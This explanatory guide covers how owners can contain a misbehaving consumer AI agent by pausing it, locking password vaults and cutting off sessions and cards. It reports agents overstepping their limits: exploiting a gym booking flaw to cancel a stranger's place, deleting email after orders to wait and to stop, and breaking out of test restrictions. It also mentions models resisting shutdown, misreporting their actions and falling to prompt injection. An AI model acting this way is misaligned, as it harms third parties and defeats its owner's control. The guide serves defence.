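# Containing an AI agent that misbehaves: pausing it, locking its credentials and cancelling its payment cards

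## What an agent with passwords and a payment card can do, and when to contain it

An AI agent is software in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses and carries out actions with little human input. It can open websites, send email, fill in forms and make payments. In 2026, several companies offer agents to consumers. OpenAI gives paying ChatGPT users an agent with its own web browser, Anthropic offers one that works inside Chrome, and Meta's personal agent, Muse, can pay at shops with a card number that the payments company Stripe issues for a single purchase. To do such work, an agent needs access to its owner's accounts and often a means of payment.

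Sometimes an agent does something its owner did not intend. Containment means stopping further damage at that point, before anyone has found the cause or repaired anything. How much there is to contain depends on what the agent has access to, which is usually more than the owner remembers giving it.

### How an agent works, and where it runs

A chatbot in its simplest form answers and waits, while an agent works in a loop. The model reads the instruction and any other input, then picks an action. Ordinary software carries out that action, such as loading a page or clicking a button, and returns the result to the model, which uses it to pick the next action. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats this loop as the defining property of an agent, because an agent changes course as its observations change, while a fixed script does the same thing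 whatever happens. An errand that sounds simple may involve dozens of these decisions, as Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* points out, and the owner may see only the first instruction and the final report.

The loop usually ends when the model marks the task as complete, and a well-built agent also has a hard limit on rounds, time or money. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the scan could find only faults visible in the source code, so it leaves out agents that repeat themselves for other reasons. In one project, the loop ended only when the model stopped requesting web searches.

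What the owner can switch off depends on where the agent's loop runs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs as a background process on the owner's machine or on a rented server, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. Some early users ran it on a Mac Mini and sent it instructions through WhatsApp. In that setup, closing WhatsApp cuts off the channel for instructions but leaves the agent running.

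Other agents work in a browser, and which browser they use affects what accounts they can reach and how the owner can stop them. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes a browser inside the app, which starts with no logins, from an extension that works in the owner's everyday Chrome profile, where it can use every account already logged in. A third arrangement runs the browser on the provider's servers. ChatGPT's cloud browser can continue a task after the owner has closed the computer or turned off the phone, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, so shutting the laptop, probably the first thing a worried owner would try, doesn't stop it.

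### One purchase, and what the agent holds at each stage

Suppose the owner asks the agent for a pair of trail running shoes that cost $131 with shipping. At this point the agent is only a running process, a program repeating the loop with the instruction and its working notes in memory.

The shop asks the agent to sign in, so the agent needs a credential, meaning anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, a one-time code or a key. The credential may come from a credential vault (a password manager or similar store that keeps credentials encrypted and releases them on request), or the owner may type it in. Products differ in how much of the sign-in the model sees. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the owner enters the password in a separate form, the model never sees it, and ChatGPT does not store it. An owner who pastes a password into the chat instead gives the agent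 a copy, which locking the vault later will not remove.

Once the shop accepts the password, it starts a session, the logged-in state that a website keeps after sign-in. The browser usually proves it is logged in with a cookie, a small piece of data sent with every request, so the agent no longer needs the password. Notebookcheck, writing about the cloud browser, notes that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. The cloud browser keeps its sessions for later tasks until they expire or the owner clears them.

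An agent can also get logged-in sessions without signing in. The built-in browser in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can import login cookies from the owner's usual browser. Anthropic labels banking and email sites and puts them at the top of the import list, but every site starts out selected, so someone who clicks through quickly could hand over a bank session.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a system for the next step, payment. The agent files a request with the amount, the seller and the reason, and the owner has 30 minutes to approve it. After approval, the agent receives a virtual card, which is a card number for online use that the issuer can limit or close without affecting the owner's main card. The agent enters the number in the checkout form. The shop asks the card issuer to approve the purchase and reserve the money (authorization), then collects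 the money later (capture).

Stripe's card number works for one purchase. Many other arrangements are looser, such as a reusable virtual card or the owner's main card saved in the shop account, where the agent can spend without having the card number. Even with Stripe's single-use number, the agent keeps its permission to file new requests, and Stripe warns developers that careless handling can leave the full card number in the model's transcript and in log files.

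So by the time the shoes ship, the agent has held four different things, and each of them sits in a different place.

| What the agent holds | Where it sits | What still works if the owner removes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | The owner's computer, a rented server or the provider's servers | Open sessions, passwords and cards, for anyone or anything else that has them |
| Credential | The vault, plus any copy the agent has read | The process, the sessions it has already opened, the card |
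| Session | A cookie in the agent's browser, matched by a record at the website | The process, which can sign in again if it still has the password; the card |
| Card number | The card issuer, plus copies in transcripts or at the shop | The process, the mailbox and other accounts, any other card saved at the shop |

A single-use card number stops working after one purchase, but a session, a copied password or a reusable card can keep working after the task is done. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, told IT Brew in *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to close them. An agent that misbehaves may therefore use a login it got for another task a month earlier.

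### Signs that something is wrong

An agent's behaviour is anomalous when it does something that the task does not explain. A usable definition has to rest on what the owner can see, because the owner cannot inspect the model's reasoning with any confidence, especially in the first few minutes.

- Actions outside the task. The job was shoes, and the agent is reading the mailbox. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users to stop the task immediately if Claude turns to unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information.
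- Purchases nobody asked for. The evidence may be a card alert, an order confirmation or a request to approve a payment. A strange approval request counts even if the owner declines it, because the agent had to create it.
- Logins at odd places. A security email arrives from an account that has no part in the task, or at an hour when no task is running. Geography alone is weak evidence here: an agent on a provider's server signs in from that server, so an unfamiliar city can be innocent.
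- Repeated actions, such as the same message sent five times, a duplicate order, or a bill for model use that keeps climbing while nothing gets finished.
- Carrying on after an instruction to stop. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions an assistant that kept deleting a Meta executive's email after several such instructions.

Doing a familiar job in a new way is not a reason to contain an agent. Agents can take different actions on identical instructions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its cyber security counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. An agent that visits an unexpected website may have found a shop with a better price. An unexplained purchase or ignoring an order to stop is much less likely to be innocent. The same guidance warns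 that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which is a reason not to wait for a second sign.

### The gym-booking case

On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked an OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) identifies the model behind the agent as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

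Andrew then asked whether the agent could also move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent found that the booking system did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It tried cancelling the reservation of the stranger in first place, which it described as a test, and the cancellation went through. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes the agent's report to Andrew: "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

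Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back on the list, but it could not. The missing check let one customer remove another, but the agent had no way to add someone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent told Andrew that the stranger would have to rejoin the list themselves, apologised, and promised to leave other people's places alone.

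The story warrants some caution. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which made many readers suspicious, and neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software answered Engadget's questions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a public statement the next day that treated the case as an example of the risks in its guidance, but it relied on the ABC's report and did not confirm it independently. The account is still technically plausible, because a cancellation is one short request to a server, and a server that does not check who sent it will carry it out.

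The case also shows the limits of containment. The stranger had lost the place before Andrew knew about it, so stopping the agent once he found out could have protected only the other people on the list. No payment card was involved, so freezing one would have changed nothing. The agent needed a running process and, presumably, Andrew's own gym login, and its promise to behave did not take away either of them.

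### Three causes, and why containment need not wait for the right one

Behaviour like this can start with a simple mistake. The agent may misread an ambiguous instruction, or the model may fill in missing information with something false and act on it.

An agent can also misbehave because an attacker has planted instructions in the web pages, emails or documents it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of a to-do list with invisible text that tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and copy them into the document. The model may treat this as a request from its owner. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in internal tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with current safeguards, but says those tests may not cover new kinds of attack. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) gives a rule of thumb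 that the danger is greatest when an agent has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, a way to communicate externally, and exposure to untrusted content. An agent that handles its owner's email has all three.

Or the agent may understand the goal but pursue it in ways the owner would reject. Security agencies call this specification gaming. They give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to do what Andrew's agent did. He may be right about a gym website, but the behaviour persists in frontier models. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got around their restrictions and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Tom's Guide reports. Those agents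 were working on a hacking exercise, so they are only loosely comparable to a shopping assistant.

Telling these causes apart takes time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that the design of agent systems can obscure what caused an action, and that their logs are long, repetitive and hard to search. Asking the agent is quicker, but some AI systems have given false information about their own actions, and an agent acting on planted text may sincerely report that it followed instructions. Even a transcript may not reveal the cause. Andrew's question about the waiting list could be read as a request for information or as an order, so the same exchange is consistent with both misreading and specification gaming.

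The owner can contain the agent before finding out whether it is confused or has been manipulated. Either way, it spends money through the card and enters the mailbox through a logged-in session, so cancelling the card and ending the session will stop both.

The cause matters during the first minutes because an agent that followed hostile text may already have sent a password or card number to an attacker, who can keep using it after the agent has stopped. An owner who cannot yet rule this out should assume it has happened and deal with the credentials, sessions and cards as well as the agent's process.

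Acting early on a false alarm wastes some of the owner's time, and an interruption at the wrong moment can leave an order half placed. For most personal errands, that is a small loss compared with a drained card or a mailbox someone else controls, and a pause that keeps the agent's working state makes it smaller. The cause of the problem matters later, when the owner decides whether to restart the agent and with what access.

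## Pausing the agent

Pausing an agent stops it but keeps its working state, so it can resume later. Killing it ends its process and loses anything held only in memory. An owner can pause or kill an agent in five ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. They differ mainly in what carries out the stop. If the language model has to carry it out, the stop depends on the same judgement that has just failed.

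| Way of stopping | What carries it out | An action already under way | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The model, unless the software recognises the message as a stop command | Usually finishes | Nothing |
| Stop button or stop command | The product's software, which runs the loop around the model | The software may cancel it on its own side | Unfinished output; the conversation stays |
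| Suspending the process or virtual machine | The operating system, or the program that runs the virtual machine | Freezes halfway | Nothing at first, though connections may time out |
| Killing the process | The operating system | Breaks off halfway | Everything not yet saved to disk |
| Cutting the network | The router, or the computer's network settings | Local commands carry on | Nothing; the agent may try again when the connection returns |

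None of the five can withdraw a request that a website has already received. Once the agent has placed an order, the shop's server processes it even if the agent is then stopped. Stopping the agent only prevents later actions, so a few seconds matter when it is deleting or buying things in a loop.

### A message from the phone: the OpenClaw inbox case

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the executive whose agent kept deleting email after she told it to stop. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and instructing it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete,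 adding, "don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox.

This time the agent started deleting without asking. The screenshots she posted, which Willison (2026) reproduces, show it writing and running commands on her mailbox. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a keep list. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

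Yue sent her first message at 6:00 pm, asking what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", as she put it, and killed the processes there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though an AI system wrote that summary.

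The agent began deleting despite an instruction to wait, and then carried on despite three orders to stop. These two failures probably have different explanations.

Yue's own explanation covers the first. The conversation and the emails an agent reads both take up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills, the software replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue believes that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report, presents this as her belief and adds that the agent may have gone back to what it had been doing with the toy inbox. Her account is plausible because compaction does lose details, but it is an inference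 from the agent's behaviour.

The wording of Yue's orders to stop is a more likely cause of the second failure than lost context, because the orders were only minutes old. OpenClaw's software already had a stop command that aborted a run without going through the model, but it worked only when the whole message matched a phrase on a list. PC Gamer quotes another user's advice that sending just "stop" would have worked, repeated if several tasks were queued. Yue never sent the word on its own, so her messages presumably reached the model as ordinary conversation, which it could respond to by stopping or by continuing its task.

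The release notes for OpenClaw's test version 2026.2.24 support this reading. The developers added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list, and made the software accept trailing punctuation. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's orders would now abort the run.

PC Gamer wonders whether the episode was invented, since most people would try a plain "stop" first. The release notes don't show whether the emails disappeared, but they make it more plausible that the messages failed.

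The matching is still strict. Neither "Stop deleting my email" nor "stop, that's the wrong inbox" is on the list, though an owner might easily type either in a panic. By default, OpenClaw passes any other message sent during a run to the model the next time it calls the model, as guidance for the work in progress. To stop the agent, an owner should send "stop" by itself and explain later.

### Stop buttons, and which products have them

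With a stop button, the owner doesn't have to word an instruction to the model. The software around the model stops calling it when the owner clicks the button, so the model has nothing to interpret or refuse. This works only if the product has such a button and the owner has a working connection to the software.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The remaining six fall into neither group. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a small firm with one faulty invoicing agent might have to switch off its customer service agent too.

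The Index relies on public documents and on corrections from the developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may have a stop button that isn't documented, and some documented buttons may work badly. Still, an owner who can't find the instructions in an emergency is not much better off than one whose agent has no button. In December 2025 a customer of ServiceNow, a business software company, asked on a forum how to cancel runs that the activity screen listed as in progress (*How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, 2025). One run had ended only because it timed out.

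People had especially little control over browser agents. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use gave people no easy way to intervene between sending a request and the end of the task. Because of its cutoff date, the Index also leaves out some products that people are likely to be using now.

According to OpenAI's 2025 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, a user can pause a task, stop it and receive partial results, or interrupt it with new instructions, after which the agent continues from where it was. Only pausing and stopping contain the agent, because an interruption leaves it running and relies on the model to follow the new instructions.

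ChatGPT agent also has a "Take over browser" command, which gives the owner control of the agent's browser. OpenAI intends it mainly for entering passwords, and the agent captures no screenshots while the owner has control. It could help if the agent has stopped halfway through a checkout, because the owner can look at the page and back out of the order by hand. The browser stays logged in throughout.

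Google's agent launched as Gemini Spark. *Gemini Spark (Now Called Task)* (2026), a guide by the marketing company INSIDEA, reports that Google has since renamed it Task. A user can take control of its browser as well. But Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, they may not be able to stop an unintended action. Google sensibly advises against scheduling anything sensitive, but this doesn't help users who have already done so.

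Meta built Muse around approvals. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine and checks what Muse tries to do. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Declining a request blocks that one action and leaves the rest of the task running. Meta's executives told Axios that people who see too many requests may start approving them by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists approvals, a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and the ability to disconnect a service at any time, but it does not describe a stop button.

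Claude Cowork starts scheduled tasks only while the owner's computer is awake and the desktop app is open, according to a February 2026 Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quotes. Quitting the app therefore keeps new scheduled tasks from starting until someone reopens it.

To stop a task in OpenClaw, the owner types `/stop` in the chat where the task began. As OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains, this aborts the current work, clears the queue of waiting messages and cancels any helper agents that the task started. OpenClaw then reports how many helpers stopped and how many did not. The second number matters because an owner who sees any reply may assume that everything has ended.

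### Suspending or killing the process

If the product has no stop button, or the button fails, the owner can stop the agent through the operating system. This works only on a machine the owner controls, such as a home computer or a rented server. The operating system can stop the agent without the model's cooperation, which is especially important because, in controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

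Suspending a process makes the operating system stop giving it processor time. On a Mac or Linux machine, `kill -STOP` followed by the process number suspends the process, and `kill -CONT` with the same number resumes it. Despite its name, `kill` sends many kinds of signal, and only some of them end a process. A program cannot ignore the stop signal. Its memory stays as it was, including the instruction, the notes and any password the agent has read, and may later help to explain what happened.

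The command freezes only the process it names. If the agent has started a separate program to work through a mailbox, that program keeps running. Suspending a whole virtual machine avoids this because it freezes everything inside. Putting a computer to sleep has much the same effect, so closing a laptop's lid normally pauses an agent running on it until the laptop wakes.

OpenClaw's background program, the Gateway, has a watchdog that kills it when its main part makes no progress for five minutes. Suspending the Gateway should not trigger the watchdog, because the watchdog is part of the same process and freezes with it. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, the watchdog also restarts its count after a suspension such as laptop sleep.

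Killing the agent is quicker than pausing it but loses more. An ordinary request to quit lets the program tidy up first, while a forced kill ("Force Quit" on a Mac, "End task" in Windows, `kill -9` in a terminal) ends it at once. With an agent, tidying up can include finishing some of the work the owner is trying to stop. According to OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision*, when the system's service manager stops the Gateway, active work has up to 315 seconds to finish on Linux and 5 seconds on a Mac. In OpenClaw's newer page on restart recovery, the Gateway instead aborts running work promptly, normally allowing two seconds for a final partial reply. An owner who doesn't know which version is installed should be prepared for the longer wait, which on Linux can last over five minutes, longer than Yue's whole exchange with her agent.

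Killing the agent's process destroys any work it hasn't saved. OpenClaw keeps conversations in a database on disk, so the transcript survives, but a half-written reply or the state of a running command may not. An agent that kept its plan only in memory would lose the plan. Suspending the process is better if the owner can do it within a few seconds, because it preserves the agent's state and the owner can still kill the process afterwards. If the owner would have to look up the command while the agent is deleting email, forcing the program to quit is better.

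### Cutting the network

Turning off Wi-Fi or unplugging the network cable on the agent's machine affects every program on it, including helpers and background commands the owner doesn't know about, so this method ranks last even though it destroys less than killing the process. Most consumer agents call a model on a provider's server, so without a connection they can't choose their next action or reach the mailbox or the shop.

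A computer disconnected from the network can still do work that doesn't need a connection. A command that is already deleting local files will continue, and an agent whose model runs on the same computer can keep working on local files indefinitely. A program that has been retrying may resume when the connection returns, so the owner should stop the process before reconnecting.

An owner who disconnects the machine remotely while away from home cannot send it any more commands. Switching off the home router means the owner needs another connection, such as a phone on mobile data, to lock passwords and freeze cards. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, unplugging the home router does not stop it and only hides what it does next.

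### Why a stopped agent starts again

A pause can fail because the computer restarts the agent. Programs meant to run all the time usually run under a service manager (launchd on a Mac, systemd on most Linux machines), which starts them at login or boot and restarts them after a crash. OpenClaw's documentation for the Mac gives automatic start and built-in restart as reasons for using launchd. The service manager handles a forced quit like a crash, so it may restart the agent within seconds of the owner stopping it.

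Owners could once reasonably hope that a restarted agent would come back idle. In the version of OpenClaw described on the restart recovery page, the Gateway looks for work that the shutdown interrupted and sends the agent one message asking it to inspect the current state and continue. It does this even after a forced kill. The message goes into the agent's transcript but does not appear in the control panel's chat view, where the owner sees only the agent's answer. If Yue killed the processes at the Mac mini today, as she did in February, her agent could resume working in the inbox shortly afterwards.

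Resuming a task after a restart is sensible for its intended purpose, saving long work that a power cut would otherwise ruin. OpenClaw also has the agent check what has changed before it repeats anything. But that check relies on the model's judgement, and the recovered task is the one the owner wanted to end. Queued messages also run after the restart, and replies the agent had already produced remain queued for delivery.

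OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether work resumes after a normal shutdown. The recovery page covers any orderly stop or restart, but *Manage the Gateway service* says that an ordinary stop, at least one requested through the chat, schedules no recovery. It is safer to assume the work will resume. Sending `/stop` before the shutdown should help, because it ends the task itself, and for helper agents OpenClaw treats an explicit stop as final even after a restart.

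The owner then has to keep the service from starting again. On a Mac, `openclaw gateway stop` lasts only until the computer restarts, but adding `--disable` keeps the service stopped until someone deliberately starts it. Linux doesn't have that option, and a stop there lasts until the next login or boot. Linux users can instead "mask" the service in systemd, which blocks even a deliberate start.

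On a Mac, OpenClaw refuses a stop command that the agent runs through its own shell, and requires one from an outside terminal. A stop requested in the chat may get the reply "Scheduled Gateway stop", which confirms only that the request is queued. Stopping the Gateway is simpler for owners who start it by hand in a terminal window, because no service manager restarts it.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has a platform for building agents, which handles interruptions similarly to OpenClaw. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* explains that, by default, the platform saves the partial output of an interrupted turn and schedules either a continuation or a retry. A developer can force a helper agent to stop, but according to Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, it starts again with its stored data intact the next time another part of the program calls it. Someone using an agent built on such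 a platform may have no way of knowing that it can resume or restart in these ways.

Scheduled tasks are a more ordinary cause, because stopping today's run usually leaves the schedule in place. In OpenClaw, scheduled jobs keep their timetable through a restart and have their own rules for catching up on missed runs. Claude Cowork automatically runs a missed task once the computer wakes or the app opens. An owner who shuts the laptop to stop a bad task could set off the next run by opening it an hour later to investigate.

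Gemini keeps its schedules on a separate page, and Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* explains how to pause each one. Pausing is the better choice at this stage because deleting the task's conversation, which also deletes its schedules, may remove the owner's best record of what the agent did.

A sub-agent is a separate agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a job, with its own loop and its own calls to the model. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five sub-agents active at a time, and those can start others, down to five levels. A sub-agent does not stop when the agent that started it finishes or times out, so a quiet main conversation is weak evidence that the work has stopped. Finding what is still running takes a separate check.

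`/stop`, the broadest of OpenClaw's stop commands, stops the agent and its helpers but not commands that the agent deliberately started in the background. OpenClaw's instructions for ending such a command are to ask the agent to kill it, which is a poor option if the owner no longer trusts the agent. Stopping the whole Gateway or shutting down the machine is safer.

The owner can do none of this when the agent runs on a provider's servers. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and Android Authority's *Google's Gemini Spark is ready to run your digital errands* describes an agent that finishes its task with all the user's devices switched off. The owner has to sign in from any working device and use whatever stop control the product offers. If there is no such control or it fails, the remaining option is to take away what the agent needs for its next action, starting with its access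 to passwords and accounts. Whether to do that before trying to pause the agent depends on how fast the damage is growing.

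## Locking the credential vault

Locking a credential vault keeps an agent from getting any more passwords out of it. The owner can usually lock it with one click and unlock it by typing the master password, so locking it on a false alarm does little harm. The agent keeps any passwords it has already read, and its open sessions stay open. How much the lock helps depends mostly on how the agent was getting its passwords.

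### What locking does to the keys

A password manager computes a decryption key when the owner types the master password, then holds the key in the computer's working memory. Locking the vault discards the key, as Goldberg explained in *Just in Time Decryption* (2013), an article for users of the password manager 1Password. The encrypted data stays on the disk, but nothing can decrypt it until the owner unlocks the vault, which recomputes the key. Even when unlocked, 1Password decrypts only the item in use, so signing in to one shop doesn't put the other passwords into memory.

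Bitwarden, another password manager, still keeps some secrets in protected memory when its app has been unlocked once and then locked again, according to its developer documentation, *Lock states*. This lets the owner unlock the app by fingerprint or PIN, and restarting the app clears those secrets. Logging out, unlike locking, removes the vault data from the device, and logging back in requires the master password, any second factor and an internet connection. Choosing "Never" as the timeout undermines these protections because, according to Bitwarden's *Automatic Logout or Lock*, it stores the encryption key unencrypted on the device, where an agent that can read the owner's files might find it.

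People have also questioned whether locking clears memory as thoroughly as the companies claim. In *Data encrypted in Locked mode?*, a thread on Bitwarden's forum, one user says that keys and even the master password remain in memory until the app's process ends. A 2019 report made a similar complaint about 1Password for Windows. 1Password replied that versions since March 2020 clear memory much faster, and that the problem only threatened computers that were already compromised.

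That reply is less reassuring if the agent can run commands under the owner's user account, because the agent then has much of the access an intruder would have. A confused agent is unlikely to search another program's memory for passwords, but one following an attacker's instructions might. Quitting the password manager after locking it takes a second and removes most of the doubt about whether passwords can still be read from memory.

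The owner also has to lock the vault on the machine where the agent runs. Locking it on a phone does nothing to an unlocked copy on the agent's Mac mini. On a single computer, the 1Password app and its browser extension can lock together, but 1Password has a help page for cases where they don't, so it is worth checking both. Putting the Mac to sleep also locks 1Password if the owner has turned that setting on. If "Unlock with device" is on, the vault can reopen when the owner unlocks the Mac to see what happened.

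After locking the vault, the owner should dismiss any unlock prompt they didn't start, because in the minutes after an incident the agent may well have triggered it. Bitwarden can hold SSH keys, which programs use to log in to servers. Even when locked, it can still list the public halves of those keys, and a program that then tries to use one triggers a prompt asking the owner to unlock the vault.

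### Three ways an agent gets passwords

| How the agent gets passwords | What it can reach | What locking stops | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner pasted them into the chat or left them in a file | The passwords themselves | Nothing | Rotate all of them |
| It controls a browser where the owner's vault is unlocked | Logins for any site it visits, and possibly the whole vault | Further filling by the extension | Close any open vault page; rotate what the agent may have seen |
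| It requests a login, and the vault fills it in unseen | The logins the owner approved for that task | New approvals, but possibly not logins already approved | Quit the browser and disconnect the agent |

People paste passwords into the chat because the agent would otherwise stop at every login page. According to Wang, in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, this scatters secrets across agents, prompts and logs. Deleting the chat message may leave the other copies, so only changing the password on the website makes them useless.

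An agent that controls a browser with an unlocked vault can reach passwords the owner never meant to give it, because a password manager's extension fills in logins for whoever is using the browser. In January 2026, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen) described a prompt injection attack, reported by Stav Cohen and the research team at Zenity, whose planted text could arrive in a calendar invitation. If the extension is unlocked, the assistant may be able to make it fill in logins. It may also be able to open the 1Password website, where the extension signs in automatically, and then view or edit items and change account settings as the owner could.

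The extension fills a login only on a site that matches the saved address, asks for confirmation before filling in credit cards, and has no command for exporting everything at once. The lack of an export command is weaker protection against an agent than against a person, who is more likely to give up on opening items one by one. Locking is much stronger protection because, according to Hall and Sen, a locked extension can't fill or act until the user unlocks it again. Their assurance covers only the extension, so an owner who finds a 1Password web page already signed in should sign out there as well.

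1Password has since narrowed the gap with Agentic Mode, which hides the extension's interface when a compatible agent takes over the browser and limits the agent to logins the owner has approved. Cohen and Culea (2026) say in *1Password for Claude* that it works even for people who never connected 1Password to an agent. An August 2026 update, described in 1P_SimonH's *1Password in the browser 8.12.32*, also blocks automatic sign-in to the 1Password website while Agentic Mode is on. Both protections depend on the extension recognising the agent, so they may not work against a homemade agent that controls the browser in some other way.

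Agentic Mode can make it harder for the owner to lock the vault in an emergency. 1Password says users can't interact with the extension while the mode is active, and that closing Claude's tab group ends it. But Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says they can open the extension at any time to cancel the task. An owner who clicks the extension and finds no lock button should lock the desktop app instead.

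### 1Password for Claude

In the safest of the three arrangements, the model never receives the password. The best-documented consumer example is 1Password for Claude, which launched on 16 July 2026. Anthropic describes it as a beta for paying users of Claude's desktop app on a Mac.

The owner connects Anthropic's app to 1Password once. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing system to check that the program requesting access is Anthropic's, and saves the connection. After that, each agent session gets its own cryptographic keys, and no session can see a login released to another.

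When Claude reaches the login page of the shoe shop from the earlier example, it sends a request, and the 1Password desktop app displays the matching login along with any reason Claude gave. 1Password treats that reason as an unverified claim and shows it as plain text. The owner approves the login with a fingerprint, picks a different one or refuses. If the owner approves, Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the password and submits the form. If the login fails, the extension wipes the fields before Claude starts reading the page again. Claude receives the item's title, the username and the saved web addresses, but never the password or the one-time code.

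The extension keeps the approved login in memory, encrypted with keys for that session, and never writes it to disk. 1Password says this copy is destroyed when Claude signals that the task is complete, the browser closes, or nine hours pass.

Locking the app is not on that list. It should stop the release of new logins, because the owner approves each request in the desktop app. 1Password warns that with Browserbase, a service that runs browsers for agents, a request may hang if the app is locked. But 1Password's documentation doesn't establish that a lock immediately clears the logins already approved. In its January advisory, 1Password promised that a locked extension can't fill anything, which would suggest that those logins become unusable, but the advisory predates the Claude integration by almost six months. It is safer to assume that the copy survives the lock.

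This matters more if the owner has just paused the agent. A paused agent never signals that its task is complete, so the approved login could stay in the browser's memory for up to nine hours and still be there when the agent resumes. Quitting the browser removes the login. On a Mac, that means choosing Quit, because closing the last window usually leaves the browser running.

Locking 1Password leaves it paired with the Claude desktop app. To prevent new requests as well, the owner can open Customize in the Claude app, then Connectors, and select Disconnect next to 1Password.

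1Password also publishes the risks it accepts in this design. Someone who can already run programs on the Mac as its owner can interfere with the protections. 1Password relies on the Claude app to report its sessions accurately, although a compromised app would still need the owner's approval for each release. Once the extension submits a password, the website and any script running on that page have it. After a login succeeds, 1Password cannot control what the agent does in the account.

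Locking the vault won't stop an agent from using a site it has already signed in to, which is the situation most owners will face. If Claude has signed in to a shop and keeps ordering shoes, for example, the orders will continue after the owner locks the vault.

### Other agents and other password managers

In October 2026, 1Password extended the method to other companies' agents under the name 1Password for Agents. Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot came first, and TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* listed products from OpenAI and more from Anthropic as coming soon. The details of the Claude version may not carry over to these integrations. According to Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026), how often the user has to approve a login varies between integrations, but the user can disconnect any of them at any time.

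Bitwarden's counterpart, the Agent Access SDK, is a toolkit for developers. The agent sends an encrypted request for one credential. If a person approves the request, the toolkit releases that credential and closes the connection. The next login needs a new request and approval. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* calls the toolkit a very early alpha and advises testing it with sample data only.

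The two designs differ in where the password ends up. 1Password's extension types it into a web page while the agent isn't viewing the page. Bitwarden's toolkit passes it to a program the agent is running, as an environment variable (a named value that a program can read when it starts). Bitwarden says this keeps the password out of the chat history, but locking the vault doesn't remove it from the running program. To contain an agent set up this way, its owner should end that program and rotate the credential.

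### Cutting off a machine account

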